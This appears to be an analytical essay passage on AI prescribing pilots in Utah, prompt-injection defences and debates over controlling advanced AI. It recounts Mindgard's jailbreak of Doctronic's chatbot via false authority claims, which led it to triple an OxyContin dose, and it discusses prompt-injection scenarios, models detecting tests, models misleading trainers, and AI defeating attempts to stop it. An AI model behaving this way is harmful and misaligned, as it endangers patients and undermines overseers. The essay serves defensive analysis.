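Both pilots reduce physician review in stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients before it goes out. For about 500 more patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions each day after the system has issued them. After that, physicians check a sample once a week. Doctronic's pilot also began with a physician approving every renewal. In its later stages, physicians check renewals after they are issued, and then check only a random sample.

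These stages are good at finding common mistakes. If physicians find no serious error in 100 patients, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3%. After 600 patients without one, the limit is still 0.5%. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Even so, it is mostly the short list of drugs that protects patients from rare mistakes, because the wrong acne cream is unlikely to kill anyone.

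Doctronic's first results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewing physicians work for the company. Utah has started an independent review. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the system declined to renew, the physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the state's medical board, adds that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another, and that one drug had come off the list.

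All of this evidence is about patients using the system as intended. The best public evidence on deliberate attacks comes from Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI. In January 2026, its researchers used false claims of authority to jailbreak Doctronic's public chatbot, which then tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and described methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. A Mindgard executive told Axios, in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), that the chatbot was among the easiest targets of his career. Mindgard had reported the problem to Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message saying it was resolved. Mindgard wrote again to say it wasn't, but Doctronic closed that report too.

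Mindgard hadn't tested the system that renews prescriptions. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said the same attack would fail there. The pilot system takes the drug from the patient's records and checks the dose against an outside database, so a chatbot that promises more OxyContin can't supply it. Pavelle also doubted that there was much of a black market for statins, a common cholesterol drug.

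This is a good answer to the most alarming of Mindgard's results, but less so to subtler ones. An attack that changed the AI's summary of a patient's symptoms could get an unsuitable renewal for a drug on the list, at the normal dose. A physician checking the renewal might not catch this, because physicians rely partly on information the AI has gathered. A patient can also lie to a human doctor, so the AI may not make this kind of exploit any easier. An outside test of the pilot system would help settle the question.

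In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That argument gets weaker with each stage of the pilot, and later the state will have to rely on the limits built into the system and on what it learned from the earlier stages.

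A later version of the model may also behave differently from the one the physicians checked. Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that this can happen without any visible change to the product's own code, because the model often comes from another company. Ideally, an update would send the system back to an earlier stage.

### Protections that don't rely on the model refusing

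Doctronic defends its pilot by arguing, in effect, that it doesn't matter much if someone jailbreaks the model. Security engineers like this kind of argument because they can check it by reading the code that limits a refill to drugs on a list. They can't confirm in the same way that a model will always refuse.

The simplest protection is to give the agent few permissions. Just after the Binance theft, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook advised companies in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026) to separate permission to read from permission to change, and permission to write a message from permission to send it. An AI that summarises documents doesn't need access to the whole customer database or the ability to send files to any address. Lee thinks telling the model to ignore outside instructions isn't enough, because the system should limit the damage even when somebody fools the model.

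Limiting an agent's permissions can't stop an attack that uses something the agent has to be able to do. The second contest included many of these attacks. An email assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, and the attacker needed only that permission to make somebody miss a deadline. A programming agent has to be able to edit code to fix bugs, and an attacker can use that ability to add one.

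A company can require a person to approve an agent's most important actions. That person should see the action itself, such as a payment's amount and destination account, because a hijacked agent may describe it misleadingly. Dziemian and colleagues note that agents' logs of their actions are too long and complicated for people to inspect properly. Someone who spends ten seconds reviewing each of 1,000 actions a day will spend nearly three hours on them, and by the end will probably be clicking "approve" without reading. Approval works better if the agent needs it for only five actions a day.

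The remaining protection is to make actions reversible. An agent can move files to a folder where they stay for 30 days instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next day. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and can stop it. Binance saw the first large transfers and began to investigate, but it lost time working out how to revoke access during the theft. It got other platforms to freeze about $2.85 billion. Leaked information is harder to recover than stolen money, because nobody can make people forget a medical record they have read.

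Limited permissions and human review work well together. Suppose an attacker sends a company's email agent 1,000 prompt injections a year and 1% of them, or ten, fool the model. If eight of the ten try something the agent has no permission to do, and a person catches one of the other two, the company has one incident a year to reverse. To get the same result by training alone, the developer would have to cut the model's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%.

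Companies don't always use these protections because they can make a system less useful, as when an agent can't send email. In Utah, Doctronic already hopes to expand to more drugs, and Nolla to patients as young as 13. Each expansion may be reasonable, but it loosens the limits around the model, so the system relies a little more on the model itself.

### Failures that nobody can repair afterwards

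So far, somebody has always been left to fix the problem. Binance replaced its devices, and Utah can cancel a pilot. Some researchers think this won't be true of much more capable AI. If they are right, releasing a model and learning from what users find would stop working when failures do the most harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made this argument in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. It goes roughly like this:

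1. At some level of ability, an AI with harmful aims could defeat any attempt to stop it.
2. The first time people run a system at that level, a serious enough failure would kill everyone, so nobody could study the failure and try again.
3. Developers can test their methods only on weaker systems, or in conditions where failure is survivable. Those methods may stop working when the system is more capable and failure isn't survivable.
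4. The methods therefore have to work on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

If the first step is right, the second is hard to reject, because a patch needs somebody to write it. The limits that make Utah's pilots safe wouldn't help much either, since a sufficiently capable system might persuade a person to approve an action or find an unknown flaw in the code that restricts it. GPT-6 Astra already has some ability to find such flaws.

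The third step is the weak one. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, so the dispute is over how much of what they learn will still apply to stronger ones. The argument also depends on a fairly sharp line between systems that people can survive getting wrong and systems they can't. If abilities grow gradually and many systems of similar strength are running at once, people may see serious but survivable failures before any that aren't survivable.

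Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, replied later in 2022. He agreed that people have to get the first critical try right, but he thought Yudkowsky tended to conflate this with the claim that they can't learn much from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can deliberately produce small versions of the feared failures, such as a model that misleads its trainers, and see which methods detect or prevent them, just as engineers test steel before building a bridge that has to work the first time.

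The record on jailbreaks gives Christiano some support. Developers learned enough from attacks on older models to make the newest ones far harder to break, at least in the areas they worked on. But tests built around weaker models missed the weaknesses of both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Models are also getting better at detecting tests, which makes good behaviour in an experiment less informative.

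Christiano's argument shows that learning in advance is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will do enough of it. He noted himself that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build the system. A company that leaves easily found jailbreaks in its model, as SpaceXAI did with Grok 4.5, may not pay for an expensive test for a problem nobody has seen yet.

### What jailbreaks imply about a model's aims

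In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that a jailbroken model does what the person who jailbroke it wants, so control passes from the developer to another human. They therefore rejected the view that jailbreaks are a sign that people will lose control of advanced AI. On their account, jailbreaks are a problem of misuse and give little reason to expect a model to pursue aims of its own.

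This is right about most of the exploits users have found. The people who wrote DAN prompts wanted forbidden answers and got them, so if anything the models followed their instructions too readily.

The argument is less reassuring for anyone who runs an agent. A prompt injection also puts a human in control, but that human is an attacker, and the owner never finds out if the attack is well hidden. A bank that loses its money because its agent followed a thief's instructions isn't much better off than one whose agent acted on its own plans.

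Belrose and Pope also leave out what jailbreaks show about training. Refusal training often fails when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form. Developers use broadly similar methods to teach models to be honest and to accept correction, so that training might also fail in situations unlike any it covered. Jailbreaks are therefore some evidence that developers can't yet rely on training alone, even though they aren't evidence that models have hidden aims.

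The strength of that evidence depends on whether models fail only when someone attacks them. Attackers may try hundreds of thousands of prompts to find one that works, and ordinary use doesn't involve that kind of search. A model that fails only under such pressure could be safe in a setting with no attackers, but an agent that reads the open internet is exposed to them.

A model that nobody could jailbreak would be a great improvement, because it would refuse to help a terrorist however the request was worded. But a model with aims of its own might refuse just as firmly, so researchers could infer little from the refusals about what the model would do when nobody was asking it for anything. To find that out, they have to watch how models behave when no one is attacking them.
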